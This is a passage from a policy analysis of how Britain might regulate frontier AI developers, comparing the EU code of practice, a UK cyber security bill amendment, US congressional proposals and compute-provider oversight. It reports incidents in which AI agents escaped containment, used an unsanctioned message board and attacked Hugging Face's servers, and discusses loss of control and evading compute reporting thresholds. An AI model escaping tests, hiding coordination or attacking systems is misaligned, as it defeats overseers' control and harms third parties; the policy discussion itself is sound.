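The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must find another way to do so. Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was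 on the initial list. All these developers must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

None of this would help much with the applicant whose repaid debt was missing from a loan summary. The four kinds of systemic risk that the code requires developers to examine are biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, and an unreliable summary doesn't fall under any of them. The developer would have to tell product makers about the model's known limitations, which might prompt the bank's supplier to add a check, but the developer would not normally have to fix the fault.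 A financial regulator would still need to ask European banks about their loan files.

### The intermediaries inside the EU's system

Signatories must generally have independent outside evaluators test models in the higher tier. The code allows exceptions when the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or when the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but a company that sets awkward terms may more easily fail to find one.

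The company chooses the evaluator and normally pays for the work, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The Commission's power to evaluate the model itself, or to appoint independent experts to do so, can reduce the evaluator's temptation to be lenient. Its scientific panel can also alert it to a risk. An evaluator who hides a failure therefore runs some chance that a second team will find it, although the deterrent will be weak until the Commission has carried out some of these checks.

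Standards bodies will matter more later, because a formally accepted European standard carries a legal presumption of compliance that the code does not. The people who write a future standard for general-purpose models, many of whom may come from industry, will therefore have more influence than those who wrote the code.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

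The first cases may concern escaped AI agents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped. Chi Onwurah noted in her House of Commons letter that OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board before they attacked Hugging Face. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

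The Act may not cover what happened. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the escapes. The Commission could reply that an attack on another company's servers is not a laboratory test, or that a developer's duty to manage risk begins before release. The exemption would also be harder to invoke if the agents were running on a model already on the market. The committee's fourth gap, weak controls on what developers do internally, may therefore partly exist in Europe too.

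### An amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In June a peer told the Lords that ministers were legislating across sectors on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). By October the government was considering using cyber security legislation to address a small part of AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. He told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. The Cabinet Office said the same day that the work would cover loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight.

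A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI-related cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers, under which ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused.

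The bill would apply to developers based on who their customers are. It covers the networks and computer systems behind services such as energy, transport and healthcare, and would bring important suppliers to those services under regulation. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. This resembles the regime for critical third parties in finance, extended to other sectors and to AI itself. Sector regulators such as Ofgem, which oversees energy, enforce the existing cyber security rules and would have a large part in enforcing the new ones.

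This arrangement would clearly cover an agent that broke into a hospital's network. Coverage would be doubtful for an agent that escaped from a test and broke into a software company, and might depend on whether the agent's developer also supplied an essential service. A model that coached someone in making a pathogen would probably fall outside the regime, since this need not harm any network. The bank's faulty loan summaries would probably fall outside it too, unless someone could present them as a security incident.

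Even within its subject, the amendment leaves developers' exact duties to be settled later. Telecompaper reports that the government would follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Smith was writing on 24 October, when the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and thought the following Monday was probably Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair whatever one thinks of the powers. Wide discretion suits a fast-changing technology, but it also leaves a future minister free to do almost nothing.

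### Three proposals in the US Congress

Since most leading developers are American, a US law could do more for British users than a British one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

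Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to how governments treat new medicines. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

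Other American plans would rely more openly on intermediaries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a body like FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry, a sanction that most trade associations lack. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories sort models into published hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

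If Congress passed any of these, a British bank would get a better-tested model without any action by Parliament. The bank would also depend on American officials to decide which risks mattered, and those officials would have no particular reason to think about British loan applicants.

### The government's case against a British law

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC why the government was not legislating. He argued that Britain relies on the most advanced systems built in the United States and should avoid making them harder to get (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive". He also said that developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which limits what British legislation can achieve (Business Quarter, *Government resists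 mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching them disappear, he said (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

Officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. If that happened, AISI would have to wait until models were released, and Britain would know less about new dangers than it did before it had a law.

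The government would rather work through the G20, the group of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for this on 30 November in an exchange with MPs, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should stay in control of AI at every level. Developers should be open about known risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. And governments should aim to get the most good out of the technology. Burnham said that some people in the leading companies had told the government that intervention was needed.

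Like the five principles of 2023, Burnham's principles are non-statutory, so for now they depend on companies' consent. Burnham called for independent verification and rapid incident reports, and six days later his business secretary ruled out a legal requirement for independent testing. The two positions are compatible if companies volunteer, or if an international agreement eventually binds them.

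Reynolds's position also seems inconsistent with the government's cyber amendment, which Smith reads as letting ministers require developers to test their models. The most likely explanation is that ministers are comfortable with a discretionary power over suppliers to essential services, but not with a duty that applies before every release. If so, the government has accepted that British law can bind foreign developers, and the disagreement is about how much the law should require of them.

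### Would the developers leave?

Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign carmakers and drug companies accept British safety rules because they want British customers, and the UK's data protection law already applies to companies overseas.

A developer that thought only about money would usually stay in the British market if the law placed a testing duty on it. Suppose it earns £500 million a year in Britain and the duty would cost £10 million. It would lose far more by leaving than it saved. The case for leaving is stronger if the developer expects 20 countries to copy the duty, each with its own tests, because the total cost would be £200 million and every release might wait for the slowest regulator. The UK could avoid much of this cost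 and delay by accepting the evidence that developers already prepare for the EU.

The EU offers some evidence about delay. Smith, arguing against the amendment, cites as a warning research from the Centre for the Governance of AI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or a company's decision to launch at home first. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would account for 4 releases in 100. One missing frontier model could matter more than several minor ones, particularly to people defending computer networks, but the effect would still be far smaller than a complete loss of access.

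Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, which has more than six times as many people. It also can't do much about a decision made in Washington, and Reynolds's argument about that risk is stronger than the commercial one. British officials have reason to worry, because the White House barred them from testing advanced American models until it relented in October.

However, that danger exists even without a British law. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of action by the US government. British users lost access although Parliament had done nothing to provoke the interruption. Not legislating may lower the risk of another interruption but cannot remove it, and a country that depends so heavily on foreign models has reason to prepare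 for one either way.

On the G20, the committee agrees that Britain should seek an international convention in addition to domestic law, and has asked for evidence on how to get one in 2027. Treaties are slow. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights took about two years to negotiate, and countries then had to ratify it. Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter in which AISI said, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports that Onwurah wants regulation urgently because of AI's threat to encryption.

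A modest law might also help the negotiations. A British diplomat who asks other countries to require incident reports will be in a stronger position if Britain requires them. Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London, and other leading developers have offices and paying customers in Britain, so they have something to lose there. This weakens the objection Reynolds would make, that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having developers and no rules.

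### What a central regulator would not know

Another objection is that existing regulators know their sectors best, as ministers have argued since 2023. This is a convincing argument against a single body that would govern every use of AI.

The argument has much less force against a regulator that deals only with developers. Whether a company guards its model's files, contains its agents during tests or hides a dangerous result is not specific to a sector such as mortgage lending. The EU divides the work in roughly this way, with the Commission overseeing general-purpose models and national authorities handling most of the products and uses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted a new body partly to coordinate existing regulators.

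The hard cases would involve both the sector regulator and the central one. If the FCA found that six out of 50 loan summaries left out something important, it would need to know whether the bank's product or the underlying model was at fault. It could send its files to the central regulator, which could make the developer explain the omissions and could ask the health and education regulators whether they had seen the same problem. But someone would also have to decide whether the fault was bad enough to justify retraining the model. The developer might object that the fix would make the model worse at writing software, and a regulator that knew only about models would have to ask the FCA how much a wrongly refused loan matters. A duty on developers would therefore give sector regulators more to do, because for the first time their evidence could lead to a change in the model.

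Staffing is a more practical worry. Narayan told the Commons that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. A regulator for frontier developers would want the same sort of people, and hiring them from AISI would weaken the institute.

### Models that anyone can download

Duties on developers work best when the developer keeps control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once, and a regulator can fine the company if it doesn't. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model would affect only people who had not yet downloaded it.

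The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open models. These models are cheap and easy to adopt, so they could become embedded across the British economy while their makers have no office, customers or bank account in the country. A fine would have little effect on such a company. The EU does not exempt the most capable open models from its safety duties, but it has the same difficulty enforcing them.

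A regulator therefore has to act before release. It could require the developer to test an open model on the assumption that somebody will remove the safeguards, because this usually happens. A developer in London would have to comply, but one in Hangzhou could ignore the British regulator and publish the files anyway. The regulator could tell websites that host models to take the files down, but copies would remain elsewhere. An international agreement would help most in closing this gap.

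### Computing providers as a last checkpoint

Heim and colleagues propose treating cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, which is appealing because every model needs computers to run, no matter who made it. The companies would keep AI systems secure, record who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers do with it, and cut off those who break the rules. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a version of the record-keeping job that would have required American cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report large training runs.

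A government could use cloud companies' records to discover that an unknown developer was training a frontier model. Developers could evade this check more easily if nobody combined the records. For example, a developer could split a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations equally between two cloud companies, and each would record only 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. Splitting a run this way is slow and technically awkward, and a public body that received reports from both companies could still notice it. Developers that own their data centres would escape the check altogether unless the law also covered them. Most training takes place outside Britain, so a British rule would rarely apply to it.

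Britain has more influence over where people use models. The Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical to finance, but only to keep their services running. Parliament could go further and ban cloud companies from offering a powerful model to British businesses unless its developer had filed safety evidence with the regulator. This would work even for a Chinese open-weight model, because the cloud company hosting it has British business to lose. The ban would also give cloud companies an excuse to turn away their rivals' models, so the regulator should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

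How far this would reach depends on the size of the model. The memory needed to hold a model's parameters is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most organisations would rent those from a cloud company. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Smaller models are also improving, so a model that runs on a home computer in a few years may have abilities that need a rented cluster today.

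A large bank can buy seven chips, download an open-weight model from a foreign developer and run it on its own premises. No cloud company would then see the model, and no British regulator could make the developer fix it. The FCA could still ask for the 50 loan files and tell the bank to switch the model off.
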